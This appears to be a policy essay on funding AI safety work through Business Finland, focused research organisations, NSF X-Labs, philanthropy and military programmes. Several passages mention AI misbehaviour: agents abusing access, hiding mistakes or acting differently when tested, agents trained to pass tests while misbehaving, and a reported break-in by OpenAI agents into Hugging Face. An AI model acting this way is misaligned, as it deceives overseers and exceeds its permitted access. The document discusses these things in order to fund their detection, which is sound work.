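Business Finland still divides its support for companies into grants and loans. Grants pay for earlier-stage research that creates new knowledge, while loans pay for development and trials with customers. *Research, development and piloting* gives the terms for small and mid-sized companies, and a second version covers large ones. "Industrial research" here means planned research to gain knowledge or skills for new or much better products, processes or services.

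| Company | Grant for research | Loan for development and trials |
|---|---|---|
| Small or medium-sized | 50% of costs, or 60% if the whole project is industrial research | Usually up to 50%, or 70% with a good reason |
| Mid-sized, with group turnover up to €300 million | 40%, or 50% for industrial research | Usually up to 50%, or 70% with a good reason |
| Large | 40%, or 50% for industrial research; at least 40% of costs must go to smaller firms or research organisations | Up to 50%; at least 15% of costs must go to smaller firms or research organisations |

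Business Finland's loans are cheap, usually need no collateral and run for seven or ten years. If a project fails, the agency may write off part of the debt. This eases the problem of risk that Arrow described.

Every company Business Finland funds must be seeking significant growth abroad. A small or mid-sized company must also show that without the funding its project would not happen, or would be much slower or smaller. This second requirement is almost the definition of additionality, but the main source of evidence about what the company would do without the money is the company itself.

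Universities can also get funding, but companies strongly influence which research qualifies. By 2015, Business Finland's predecessor, Tekes, was already running calls for research organisations and inviting them into joint projects based on what companies needed (Tekes 2015). Business Finland now typically pays 80 percent of a university project's cost, according to its *Co-Research*. Hanken (2024) told its researchers that a 2024 call offered 60 percent, or 70 percent with close international cooperation.

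A Co-Research project should usually involve at least three companies that could use the results. Together they should preferably pay at least 10 percent of the cost, and the size of their contribution affects Business Finland's decision. The companies cannot stop the university from publishing, except to protect trade secrets. The agency rejects a project if its long-term business potential is small compared with the money requested.

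Researchers can apply to Business Finland only through particular calls. The *Partnership model funding call for Co-Research projects*, open until the end of 2030, requires the research to fit a plan drawn up by one of Finland's leading companies. The application must include that company's view of why the project matters. A second call, *Cooperation between research organizations and SMEs*, closes on 18 December 2026 and requires at least three small or medium-sized companies to help supervise the work.

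Companies and universities can also apply together under Business Finland's *Co-Innovation* rules. At least three companies must then run their own research projects, and at least two of them must apply for funding. Public bodies can account for at most 60 percent of the total cost.

### Money for trustworthy AI

The clearest example of Finnish spending on trustworthy AI is the Artificial Intelligence Governance and Auditing (AIGA) project, which ran from 2020 to 2022 with Business Finland as its main funder. The University of Turku's *Artificial Intelligence Governance and Auditing (AIGA) 2020–2022* puts the total budget at about €4.25 million. Two universities worked with several technology companies and the Finnish tax authority on ways to govern AI systems and make their decisions easier to understand.

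The project also had a commercial purpose. Its second aim, according to the University of Helsinki's *The Artificial Intelligence Governance and Auditing*, was to find out how to turn good governance practices into products and services. Business Finland's head of AI business hoped the project would benefit the whole Finnish AI industry.

A later project pursued the same interests in banking. Tietoevry (2023), a Nordic software company, described work by the University of Turku on tools for responsible AI and by Aalto University on explaining a model's decisions to individuals. The company invited growing companies to join the steering group and use the results to govern their own AI.

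Recent AI funding has favoured growth. A call for AI projects in early 2026 offered small companies grants covering 50 percent of costs, up to €100,000, for time on the LUMI supercomputer, according to the funding guide Fundwiser. The guide advised companies growing by less than 20 percent a year not to apply. In June 2026 Business Finland approved €28 million, more than six times AIGA's whole budget, for the satellite company ICEYE, partly for AI analysis of the data it collects (Evertiq, *Business Finland approves €28M grant for ICEYE's R&D program*, 2026).

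### A testing product and a negative result

Two imaginary projects show where these rules help AI safety and where they do not.

The first comes from a Finnish start-up with 20 employees that wants to sell a tool for testing whether an AI agent will leak confidential information. Banks would pay for the tool, and an intelligence agency could use it before giving an AI agent access to its files. The start-up could approach both Business Finland and In-Q-Tel, since In-Q-Tel invests abroad and has made two investments in Finland.

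In-Q-Tel would first check whether the tool met a need on its partners' lists. Then its specialists would assess whether the test worked and whether the company could survive long enough to deliver it. If so, a development agreement of $500,000 to $3 million would suit the project well. Dreadnode is a close precedent. In-Q-Tel might still refuse if a tool already on sale did the job, because the agency could buy that one.

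Business Finland would look for exports. If the start-up planned €1 million of industrial research followed by €1 million of development, it could receive a €600,000 grant for the research and a €500,000 loan for the development. It would have to find the remaining €900,000 and later repay the loan. It would also need cash to cover much of the work in advance, because Business Finland pays grants after the company has spent the money.

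The additionality rule could cause trouble. A start-up that has just raised €15 million from investors can hardly argue that a €2 million project would never happen without the funding, though it could argue that the project would be slower or smaller.

In the second project, university researchers want €500,000 to test a promising alignment method that trains models to admit their mistakes. They find that the method mostly teaches models to hide mistakes better, and they publish the result so that other laboratories can stop using it.

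In-Q-Tel would almost certainly refuse to fund the project. There is no company to invest in and no product for other customers, so the project falls outside the overlap that In-Q-Tel looks for. Its legal form would not be the obstacle, since Yannuzzi includes grants and open competitions among the things it can fund. An intelligence agency might want the answer before relying on the method, but the CIA would have to pay for the work in some other way.

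A company would find it hard to do this project even with a 60 percent grant from Business Finland, because it would have to spend €200,000 of its own money and could expect no income. Cost sharing works only if the company can eventually earn something back on its share.

The university's chances are a little better. Under Co-Research, Business Finland could pay €400,000, and companies would be expected to contribute about €50,000. The rules already include the right to publish and some tolerance of failure. The researchers would have difficulty earlier, when they had to show business potential and find three companies that wanted the answer.

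Much would depend on how the researchers presented the project. If they proposed to turn the method into products and then discovered that it did not work, they could stay within the rules and publish a valuable negative result. It would be much harder to get money for a project designed from the start to check someone else's method, because Business Finland may accept a failure but does not normally fund people to look for one.

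A non-profit laboratory might not be able to apply. A call for clean-energy research (CETPartnership, 2025) listed no Business Finland funding for non-governmental organisations or associations without economic activity. The rule applied to that call, but it shows how an agency for economic growth can exclude organisations that do much of the independent work on AI safety.

The problem is worse when an agency counts only national benefits. Suppose the negative result saves laboratories around the world €10 million in wasted work, of which €100,000 is in Finland. In the equation from Takalo and colleagues, v is 20 if the agency counts everyone, but only 0.2 if it counts only Finland. With the state paying 80 percent, v − g × s is then below −0.6, and there are no profits to make up the difference. The agency would therefore see the project as a loss for Finland, even though it saves laboratories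 worldwide 20 times its cost.

### Creating the customer

Some supporters of this approach would answer that the state can change what will sell. If governments buy safety tests or require companies to use them, a project with no customers today could have many next year.

People involved in the Finnish projects expected regulation to have this effect. Teemu Birkstedt, a professor of practice who worked on AIGA, said that pressure across the EU for more transparent AI would "create a market" for tools that make responsible AI possible, according to the University of Turku's *DES Led Consortium Receives Major Research Funding for Artificial Intelligence Governance*. Tietoevry saw a chance for Finland to export technology that helps companies follow European rules. Both were promoting their own projects, but the mechanism is plausible, because a bank that must explain its lending decisions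 will pay for software that explains them.

Yet a legal requirement to test creates income for whoever carries out the tests, who may not be whoever invented them. Suppose the team whose test for AI agents in hospitals left it $3 million short now benefits from a new law, which requires 500 hospitals to have their agents tested every year. At $10,000 per hospital, the market is worth $5 million a year. But the method is public, so ten firms offer the test and share the work equally. If half of each fee covers the cost of testing, the original team makes $250,000 a year and needs 12 years to recover the $3 million.

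The team could keep its method secret and charge more. Other researchers then couldn't check whether the test worked, and companies might learn to pass it without becoming safer. Hospitals that only need a certificate may also prefer the cheapest or most lenient tester.

Public purchasing can be too small to sustain a market. Rubinson compares the US military's $61 billion health budget request with total American health spending of $5.3 trillion, and concludes that most medical start-ups also need civilian customers. If the US military cannot support a market for medical devices on its own, a small government office for AI evaluation is unlikely to support one for safety tests, though it might keep one or two specialist firms in business.

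A regulator also cannot sensibly require a test that nobody has yet made reliable, but the government can commission its development. Kitware's *Guaranteeing Foundation Models for High-Stakes Settings* (2025) announced a $3.7 million DARPA contract for the software company to develop a new way of evaluating AI and carry out the tests. Kitware does not have to find another customer to cover the cost of that work.

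A government could buy negative results in the same way. Before relying on an alignment method, it could pay an independent team to test whether the method works and publish the result either way. That would make the second project possible, but the state would be paying the whole cost for everyone's benefit, as an ordinary funder of research rather than an investor.

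## The case for time-limited non-profit laboratories

A state that pays the whole cost of a safety project still needs an organisation to carry it out. Research grants usually go to university groups, which are good at exploring questions but rarely employ enough engineers to build and maintain a large piece of software. A start-up could hire the engineers, but its investors would want something to sell. *Unblock research bottlenecks with non-profit start-ups* (Marblestone, Gamick and colleagues, Nature, 2022) proposes focused research organisations (FROs) for projects that suit neither university groups nor start-ups.

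### Too large for a university group, too unprofitable for a start-up

University researchers build careers on papers under their own names. A project that needs 20 people to work on one system for five years, and produces more software than papers, does little for those careers. In the Federation of American Scientists' *NSF Plans to Supercharge FRO-style Independent Labs*, Sam Rodriques, who developed the idea of focused research organisations (FROs) with Adam Marblestone in 2020, describes such projects as "too large and coordinated" for academic incentives. A company can organise the team but has little reason to give the result away.

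Cheap DNA sequencing is a favourite example of what a shared tool can do. According to Marblestone and Gamick, in *Field Notes on Moving Focused Research Organizations Forward*, the cost of reading a million letters of DNA fell from over $5,000 to less than a penny in two decades. Biologists found many uses for sequencing that its inventors had not foreseen. Because it was made cheap by a government megaproject, universities and companies, it is better evidence for shared tools than for focused research organizations (FROs).

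Marblestone and Gamick run Convergent Research, an American non-profit that launches FROs, and they turn away projects that could happen elsewhere. According to Convergent Research's *Get involved*, a university laboratory that only needs more money should do the project itself, and a start-up should take on any project it can do without changing its mission. This test resembles Business Finland's additionality rule and has a similar weakness, because nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise.

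In an ARPA programme such as one of DARPA's, a manager coordinates several teams that stay with their own employers, whereas an FRO puts everyone in one new organisation with a single project. The FRO structure suits work whose parts have to fit together, such as a large piece of software.

### How an FRO works

Convergent looks for projects that 10 to 30 full-time staff could finish in three to seven years for $20 million to $50 million. The Nature article allowed budgets of up to $100 million, according to the Lifeboat Foundation's extract, and its examples of suitable milestones included making a measurement system ten times sharper. Rodriques originally recommended five years of funding up front, but he now thinks the term should depend on the project.

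The founding team needs scientific, technical and management skills. Convergent takes seats on the FRO's board, deals with its funders and can help replace its executives. Each FRO recruits a committee of experts to help it find users. The FRO may license its technology to companies, but academics and non-profits keep free use of it for research.

The founders plan from the start what will follow the laboratory when its term ends. Marblestone and Gamick ask them to choose between a ".org" (a permanent foundation), a ".gov" (a service that the state supports) and a ".com" (a business), or some mixture. The fixed term lets a public funder spend $30 million on a tool without promising to support a laboratory forever.

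### How Convergent finds and vets ideas

Convergent asks scientists what is holding their field back, through interviews, workshops, fellowships and open calls. A workshop and the paper that comes out of it cost about $60,000. Marblestone and Gamick estimate that science has 100 to 200 gaps of the right size for an FRO.

Applicants send a proposal of a few pages, which Convergent's staff discuss with outside experts. Convergent has no fund of its own for FROs, so it next looks for an interested donor. The team waits until then to write a full technical proposal, with milestones and a plan for passing on the results, for experts to review. Convergent also considers whether a project could do harm, and has ruled out three or four for that reason. In one trial, the Federation of American Scientists invited forecasters to help estimate the expected value of proposed life-science FROs (*FAS Launches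 ‘FRO-casting’ Tournament on Metaculus*).

The donor's early role is a drawback for AI safety because a valuable project can stall if no donor cares about it. Public money could fill that gap. Rodriques argues that government agencies could run open calls with guaranteed money at the end.

In Britain, Convergent and ARIA received nearly 100 applications for a six-month residency and chose five teams, which pitched to a panel of funders. One team's subject was "Hardware for trustworthy AI", according to Convergent Research's *UK FRO Residency Symposium*. In April 2026 ARIA funded two of the other teams, giving £14 million to Meridial, which is developing a microscope to track connections in living brains, and £7 million to Echo Labs, which wants to forecast the condition of ecosystems (ARIA's *Designing organisations for unsolved problems* (2026)). ARIA had also planned to spend £18 million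 founding an AI safety non-profit, but cancelled that award.

### Convergent's money

The two British FROs joined ten that Convergent had already launched in the United States, in fields such as brain mapping, ocean carbon and software for mathematics. Convergent has secured almost $400 million from more than 30 donors and institutions since 2021, according to its *About us*. It also raises money for its own running costs, including $1.1 million over two years listed in Good Ventures' *Convergent Research — General Support* (2025).

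Convergent lists ARPA-E, the US ocean and weather agency NOAA and New York City's economic development corporation among its funders without giving amounts, so the public share of the $400 million is unknown. It is probably small, since the Federation of American Scientists' *Scaling Team Science is the Important Experiment We Need* (2026) credits Convergent with "hundreds of millions in philanthropic support".

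### The National Science Foundation's X-Labs

The US government is now trying a similar model on a larger scale. In May 2026 the National Science Foundation (NSF) launched X-Labs, a $1.5 billion programme for independent research teams. Like DARPA, NSF can use "other transaction" contracts, so it negotiates terms with each team.

Teams first submit a written proposal of up to eight pages. NSF invites the best to present their plans to a panel of officials and outside experts, then ranks them, giving roughly equal weight to the team and its mission. Adam Russell, the official who runs X-Labs, told Ruiz (2026), in *A New Model for Science Funding*, that the attraction was to "bet on teams rather than bet on projects". The winners then go through several phases:

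- Phase 0 lasts 9 to 12 months and pays up to $1.5 million, for the team to refine its plans and set up an independent organisation.
- Phase 1 lasts two to three years and pays up to $50 million a year.
- Phase 2 has no fixed length and is for teams that did well in Phase 1.

A team that received the maximum through a three-year Phase 1 would get $151.5 million, about three times the top of Convergent's usual range. NSF pays the team as it completes milestones and makes smaller regular payments for its quarterly reports. By Phase 1 the team must control its own hiring, spending, research and patents. Many details were unsettled in mid-2026. R&D World's *NSF's $1.5 billion X-Labs initiative promises flexibility but leaves key questions unanswered* reported that NSF had not yet written the criteria for choosing Phase 1 teams, although one set of proposals was due within weeks.

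NSF has announced five fields: scientific instruments, quantum systems, AI for physical systems such as robots, protein and genome design, and energy-efficient computing. On 7 December 2026 it named the first seven teams it intends to fund, all for Phase 0 work on scientific instruments. One of them, Theia Labs, comes from Convergent and plans to map proteins inside tissue. None of the seven works on AI safety. AI for physical systems is the closest field, but the example projects in the University of Colorado Boulder's *NSF X-Labs Initiative* concern abilities such as swarming and adaptive manufacturing. A project to prepare robots for unpredictable conditions might make them safer, though that would not be its main purpose.

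A safety team would have trouble with the rules as well as the choice of fields. In its original call, NSF excluded proposals mainly intended to develop a testbed and sought more than papers and datasets. NSF hopes the teams will produce "commercially viable platforms ready for private investment", but Rodriques had advised it to support work even if it was "deeply pre-commercial or open source". Although X-Labs gives teams the independence of an FRO, it is less suited to work that will never earn a return.

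A new field could change that. In September NSF asked the public to suggest more topics, and IFP's *How X-Labs Can Unleash AI-Driven Scientific Breakthroughs* lists secure chip verification among the projects that would suit the model. Russell also knows the subject, having helped set up CAISI.

### A five-year laboratory for testing AI agents

Suppose a team wants to extend the hospital test to other workplaces, such as banks and power companies. It builds a realistic copy of each workplace's computer systems, puts an AI agent to work in it and records whether the agent abuses its access, hides its mistakes or behaves differently when it notices it is being tested. The team lets anyone download the software but keeps some test cases secret so that developers cannot train their models to pass them.

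The laboratory employs 16 people: ten software engineers, three machine-learning researchers, two specialists in workplace computer systems and a chief executive. At an average of $250,000 a year each, they cost $20 million over five years. Computing adds $5 million, and outside teams that try to cheat the tests add $2 million. With a $3 million reserve for upkeep, the total is $30 million.

| Period | Work | Target |
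|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | Build the hospital and the bank | The tests rank ten AI agents in much the same order as closely supervised trials in real workplaces |
| Years 2 and 3 | Add 18 more workplaces | Outside teams rarely manage to train an agent that passes the tests and still misbehaves |
| Year 4 | Release the full suite | Five organisations, including a government evaluator, run it without help |
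| Year 5 | Hand over | A permanent owner has the staff and money to maintain it |

If the tests miss the first target, the funders can close the laboratory after spending about $5.4 million. A professor would struggle to do this work, because it needs ten engineers on industry wages and would produce few papers. Investors would have little reason to fund it, because anyone could copy the tool.

The laboratory would still have practical problems. Marblestone and Gamick say FROs have recruited well but struggle to match big technology companies' pay for some senior posts. This would be a bigger problem in AI safety than in most fields. The team would also need access to the newest models. Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder, warned in 2025 that independent evaluators already had trouble getting this access and that tighter security would make it harder to get. The choice of donors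 matters too, because the OpenAI Foundation is among Convergent's funders and the laboratory would be testing OpenAI's models.

### Laboratories with no end date

AI safety already has non-profit laboratories, and most have no planned end date. FAR.AI, for example, does its own research and funds other people's. It has used a $12 million grant from Open Philanthropy to support work on explaining the decisions of superhuman game-playing systems and on automated safety testing, according to its *FAR.AI Grant Program* page.

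An open-ended laboratory can drop a stale problem for a better one, which is useful in a fast-changing field. Its staff also have time to earn the trust of the companies whose models they need. But it has to keep raising money, and may neglect a finished tool because donors prefer new research. An FRO's staff can concentrate on one product, especially if they raise most of the budget at the start, as Convergent advises.

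The gap that FROs fill in biology may also be smaller in AI safety. A biologist who needs 15 engineers often has no suitable employer, but several safety non-profits already hire engineers and do work that leads to few papers. A funder could give one of them the same $30 million, targets and deadline without creating a new organisation. By Convergent's rule, that would be the right choice if the existing laboratory were willing to protect the project from its other priorities. A new FRO makes more sense when no such laboratory wants the job, or when the ones that do are too close to the companies they would test.

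### Is alignment too vague for milestones?

Like an ARPA programme, an FRO needs measurable goals, which much of alignment lacks. Schmidt Sciences, another philanthropic funder, wants researchers to understand why safety-trained models still learn goals that fail under pressure, and to find ways to oversee systems more capable than the people in charge of them. No obvious measurement would show that a team was halfway to either aim. A laboratory with strict targets might therefore spend five years on work that is easier to measure.

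Convergent had trouble with milestones even in better-defined fields. Many early FRO proposals copied DARPA's practice of writing numerical goals into contracts. Marblestone and Gamick found that teams often could not predict the right goals years ahead, so FROs now keep one long-term aim and revise their nearer goals several times a year. They also decide in advance when to consider abandoning the project. NSF similarly lets X-Labs teams renegotiate milestones and does not expect them to meet all the ambitious ones.

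A team that can rewrite its targets needs funders with enough expertise to tell a sensible change of plan from an excuse. This flexibility also does not help if the final aim is unclear. Marblestone tells founders to answer the question "What will you build?", and Convergent advises against tackling a field's biggest challenge directly. By both standards, "solve alignment" is not a suitable project for an FRO.

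An FRO could instead build something that alignment researchers need, such as 300 models with different deliberately planted faults, on which anyone could test a new method for detecting such faults. This would be a countable product in one of the areas that Delaney and Guest found companies neglecting. A university or an open-ended laboratory would be better suited to studying whether methods that work on planted faults also work on natural ones.

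### Who maintains the tests?

A test for AI agents may be out of date within a year, whereas a map of a mouse's brain can stay useful for decades. Developers may train their models on the test, the best models may all pass it, or new models may misbehave in ways its designers never considered. The UK's AI Security Institute warns that alignment methods that work on today's models "may not hold up tomorrow", and tests have the same problem. A focused research organisation that closes on schedule could leave behind tests that give false reassurance.

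Suppose upkeep takes four people and $500,000 worth of computing, or $1.5 million a year. The $3 million reserve then lasts two years. After that, each of the endings that Convergent suggests has a difficulty:

- A business could charge for running the tests, but rivals could offer the same public tests for less, and it would depend on fees from the developers it assessed.
- A foundation that spent 4 percent of its endowment each year would need $37.5 million, which is more than the suite cost to build.
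- A government evaluator could pay for upkeep from its ordinary budget. The cost is less than 2 percent of the $84 million a year that IFP wants for CAISI, but a later government could cut it.

The government option is the cheapest and fits the purpose best, because public evaluators need the tests themselves. An agency could make this option more reliable by finding the future owner before paying for the laboratory and having that owner's staff work on the suite from the second year. If no evaluator will promise $1.5 million a year for a suite that costs $30 million to build, the agency should either fund a permanent laboratory or reconsider whether anyone wants the tests.

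## The case against relying on innovation agencies

Charities and AI companies already pay for much of the AI safety work that investors avoid, and they expect to pay for far more, so the field may not need public agencies at all. DARPA also belongs to the US military and In-Q-Tel invests for intelligence agencies, and some researchers do not want to help the military or intelligence agencies use AI.

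### How much private money there is

Frontier companies do a lot of safety research themselves, but there are few figures for what they spend on it. Olson's *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (2026), a Bloomberg opinion column, roughly estimated in March that everyone working to make AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight, which would be a few hundred people. Olson thought the companies' investment in safety staff looked like a "rounding error" beside their spending on more powerful models.

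The companies also support outside researchers. Anthropic runs its own fellowship and supplies many mentors to MATS, an independent research programme, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Supporting External Safety Research* (2025). The AI company Thinking Machines offers up to $50,000 in credits for safety research on models that anyone can download, according to its *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026). In September 2026, OpenAI committed $1 billion to provide AI tools, training and technical help to the operators of essential services, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026). This should help the operators resist attacks, but it does not make the models themselves more trustworthy.

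In late 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI joined several charitable funders to create the AI Safety Fund, with just over $10 million. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, the fund's second round gave over $5 million to 11 projects chosen from more than 100 proposals, or roughly half a million dollars each.

Charitable foundations give more. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, gave away about $1 billion in 2025, according to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest of grant-makers. *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) reports that it was on track to give $2 billion in 2026. Only part of that money goes to AI safety, since the totals include global health and animal welfare. One AI safety grant, of $36 million, went to the non-profit Redwood Research in November 2025.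 After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, OpenAI brought in Redwood to help analyse what had happened. FAR.AI, the open-ended safety laboratory, secured more than $30 million in commitments during 2025 and planned to double its research staff to over 30, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026).

The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, has grown fastest. It granted only $7.6 million in 2024 (The Next Web, *The OpenAI Foundation plans to spend at least $1 billion this year*). In March 2026 its chair promised at least $1 billion over the next year for medical research, jobs, communities and "AI resilience" (Taylor, *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*). By June the foundation was finalising more than $130 million in resilience grants (Zaremba, *Resilience in the age of AI*). Resilience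 covers biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI's effects on young people as well as the safety of AI models, and neither announcement gives a separate figure for model safety.

Investors have also put more money into safety companies than the economics of public goods might suggest. *What are the fundraising trends in the AI safety market?*, a count by the market research vendor New Market Pitch, found $369 million of investment in 2024, $626 million in 2025 and $439 million in the first five months of 2026. The three largest deals of 2026 made up 81.5 percent of that year's total, or about $358 million, while the four smallest shared about $17 million. Investors are backing a few companies that they think can grow very large, as venture funds usually do.

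Far more charitable money may become available. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated that Anthropic and OpenAI's planned stock market listings would create $370 billion in new charitable assets. If donors gave away a tenth of that each year and 1 percent of their giving went to AI safety, the field would receive $370 million a year, more than ARPA-E's whole budget in 2017. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient, told Smith that funding AI safety is a natural role for philanthropy because government will not "move as fast".

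The field may also run short of people before it runs short of money. Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* discusses the possibility that donations will arrive faster than anyone can absorb them. If so, a new public programme might mostly raise salaries. An agency could spend $30 million on a laboratory for testing AI agents, and all 16 of its staff might come from other safety organisations.

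### Independence from the companies

Much of the new money comes from people and organisations whose wealth depends on companies whose models evaluators test. The OpenAI Foundation controls OpenAI, and Wojciech Zaremba, who leads the foundation's resilience programme, co-founded the company. Suppose a laboratory with 50 staff gets 60 percent of its budget from the foundation and finds a serious fault in an OpenAI model shortly before its release. Even if nobody threatens the laboratory, its director knows that 30 jobs depend on the next grant, and may soften the report or test another company's model next time.

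Evaluators can partly guard against this. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests AI models for biological risks, accepted money from the OpenAI Foundation for work on detecting outbreaks early. It told the foundation that the grant would not influence what it said about any company's models, and it says the foundation fully agreed. Such a promise protects the evaluator's findings but does not stop a funder from choosing friendlier evaluators in the next round.

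The AI Safety Fund has become less independent. The Meridian Institute, an outside organisation, ran it until June 2025, when the institute announced that it would wind down. The Frontier Model Forum, which four AI companies founded, then took over the fund.

Public grants do not give researchers access to AI companies' models. They should make it easier to publish bad news, because a public agency's budget does not depend on OpenAI's value, provided the companies do not gain influence over the agency in other ways. In November 2026 OpenAI began letting four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, assess its models and safeguards from inside the company, under rules on conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and publication set out in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outsiders "employee level" access,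 but *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (Huo, 2026) reports that the pilot appears much more restrictive. A team with a government grant would need the same permission from OpenAI unless a law gave it a right of access.

### Dependence on a few donors

Most of the $7 billion that Coefficient has given away came from one couple, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Tuna told Stanford PACS, a research centre on philanthropy, that other donors provided over $200 million in 2025. That is about a fifth of what Coefficient gave that year. FAR.AI names five main supporters, but one of them, the AI Safety Fund, gets some of its money from another, Schmidt Sciences.

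When a few funders dominate a field, researchers whose ideas they dislike have few other places to apply. An innovation agency would give them another, which would be useful even if its programme managers judged proposals no better than Coefficient's staff, because they would make different mistakes.

The money could also disappear suddenly. Much of it comes from supporters of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with each dollar. Semafor's *Tech IPOs set up windfall for effective-altruist philanthropy* (2026) notes that the movement is still dealing with the downfall of Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency billionaire who championed it. The next large donors may be Anthropic's employees. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* warns that their shares could lose value if an AI bubble bursts, or that they could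 spend the money on yachts instead of donating it.

*AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) calls independent scrutiny of AI "a derivative of frontier AI valuations". Governments cut budgets too, but usually for reasons unrelated to those valuations, so a laboratory with both public and charitable money is less likely to lose all of it at once.

### Work that private funders leave out

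Charities can pay for theory, negative results and other work that no investor would back. They also fill some of the gaps that companies leave. In 2024, for example, Delaney and Guest listed multi-agent safety as neglected, and two of the AI Safety Fund's 11 newer grants fund research on systems of several AI agents.

Some private funders have narrow rules. The AI Safety Fund limited its grants to research on models already in use, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*. That ruled out testing a model before its release, when the results could still change the company's plans. The fund now intends to spend its remaining money on "narrowly-scoped" projects.

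Larger charities have fewer limits. Endowing the upkeep of the workplace tests for AI agents would cost $37.5 million, less than 2 percent of what Coefficient expected to give away in 2026. Coefficient could afford that, but nobody can require it to pay, and voters have no say in what it funds. Asterisk asks what the coming wave of donations will mean for democracy.

Other projects need a government's cooperation as well as money. In HACMS, hackers attacked a military helicopter while it was flying, which a charity would have struggled to arrange. A charity would also find it hard to get permission to test AI agents on classified networks.

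The private funders do not think they can do everything. Berger told Smith that charities should fund public goods "before the government is ready to regulate" and train experts whom regulators could later hire. He also said that government AI safety institutes had struggled to keep staff. Zaremba acknowledges that AI companies spend heavily on model safety, but wants independent evaluators and public infrastructure for checking models in use.

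Public and private funders can also share the cost. OpenAI has contributed to the Alignment Project, a grant programme that Britain's AI Security Institute set up, helping bring total support to more than £27 million (Business Today, 2026). A public agency could add most by funding work inside government systems and tests of the companies that are the source of private donors' wealth. It has much less reason to compete with investors to fund security start-ups.

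### Should safety researchers take military money?

AICRAFT is a DARPA-funded project that lends engineers to alignment researchers. When its organisers invited applications online in early 2026, a reader who opposed war compared the announcement to an oil company recruiting at an environmental conference, and argued that safety researchers should not welcome the project. The reader wrote that militaries are the worst organisations to trust with AI because they want systems that are dangerous by design, and that better alignment would let them build more dangerous ones.

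Supporters of the project replied that refusing the money would make things worse. Their argument has three steps:

1. The US military will build AI systems whether or not alignment researchers help.
2. If those researchers refuse, fewer and less able people will work on making the systems safe.
3. The military will then use systems that are less safe than they could have been.

There is good evidence that the military will get AI whether or not alignment researchers accept DARPA grants. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all once banned military uses of their models and had gradually reversed those bans between 2024 and 2026. Alignment researchers could not have stopped this by turning down the grants.

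It is less certain whether alignment research would make militaries use AI sooner. If they can't use AI they don't trust, as AICRAFT's supporters also argued, then research that makes it more reliable will speed up its use. For example, better alignment might lead a navy to trust armed, self-steering boats enough to deploy them in 2028 instead of 2032. If the navy would have deployed them in 2028 anyway, the same research would only prevent accidents, and the argument for taking the money would be much stronger.

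Refusing the money also makes less difference than either side assumed. If a researcher turns down DARPA, gets a charity to fund the same project and publishes the results, the military can still read them. The refusal leaves military systems less safe only if nobody else would have funded the work, or if the work requires access to those systems. Nor does taking a charity's money keep a published method out of weapons. The funder has more influence on which problems researchers study, since DARPA will favour those that matter to the armed forces.

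One of AICRAFT's defenders pointed out that DARPA was paying for it from a budget for basic science, which supports the same kind of research as the NSF's grants, so researchers do not have to work on a weapon. But the budget is little guide to how their research will be used later, because DARPA exists partly to move research into military use. AICRAFT's organisers presented the military's need for reliable AI as a reason to expect much larger budgets for alignment.

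### Whether alignment to a military counts as safety

Aligning AI to a military can make accidents less likely while making deliberate abuse easier. A drone might mistake an ambulance for a tank and destroy it. Better alignment research might prevent that, perhaps by training the drone to stop and ask a person when it is unsure. But a perfectly obedient drone would destroy the ambulance if a commander ordered it to.

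The reader who objected to AICRAFT also wanted AI systems to have firm moral principles, including peace and respect for the law. A defender of the project too quickly dismissed this as a wish, not a technical proposal. AI companies already train their models to refuse some requests, and researchers could count how often a model refuses a plainly unlawful order, just as they can count how often it asks for guidance. They would still have to decide which orders are unlawful and get the military to accept a system that might refuse an order.

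### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A dispute in 2026 showed how the US military can react to restrictions on its use of AI. Anthropic had relaxed its terms for national security customers, but its contracts still banned using its model Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told his department to require suppliers to allow "any lawful use" of their AI. He met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave him three days to accept, but Anthropic refused.

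On 3 March Hegseth declared Claude a "significant supply chain risk", and the department ordered staff to remove it within 180 days. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) bases this account on the appeals court's opinion.

The Pentagon holds that it should not have to rely on a supplier whose restrictions could interfere with essential operations, as Eastman (2026) explains in *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'*. Many people who dislike autonomous weapons could accept part of this. Elected governments, unlike private companies, answer to voters for how they fight. Commanders also need to know that a tool will keep working during an operation.

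Anthropic says the government went much further than choosing another supplier. In its court petition, the company argues that the Pentagon's reading of the law gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without any sign of hostility or bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Anthropic also says Hegseth skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. It warns that other American companies could now be punished for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

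The appeals court ruled two to one for the Pentagon on 25 September. The majority found "ample support" for the department's conclusion that keeping Claude in its systems was a national security risk covered by a 2018 procurement law. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic argues that the decision conflicts with a California federal court's ruling on a parallel designation.

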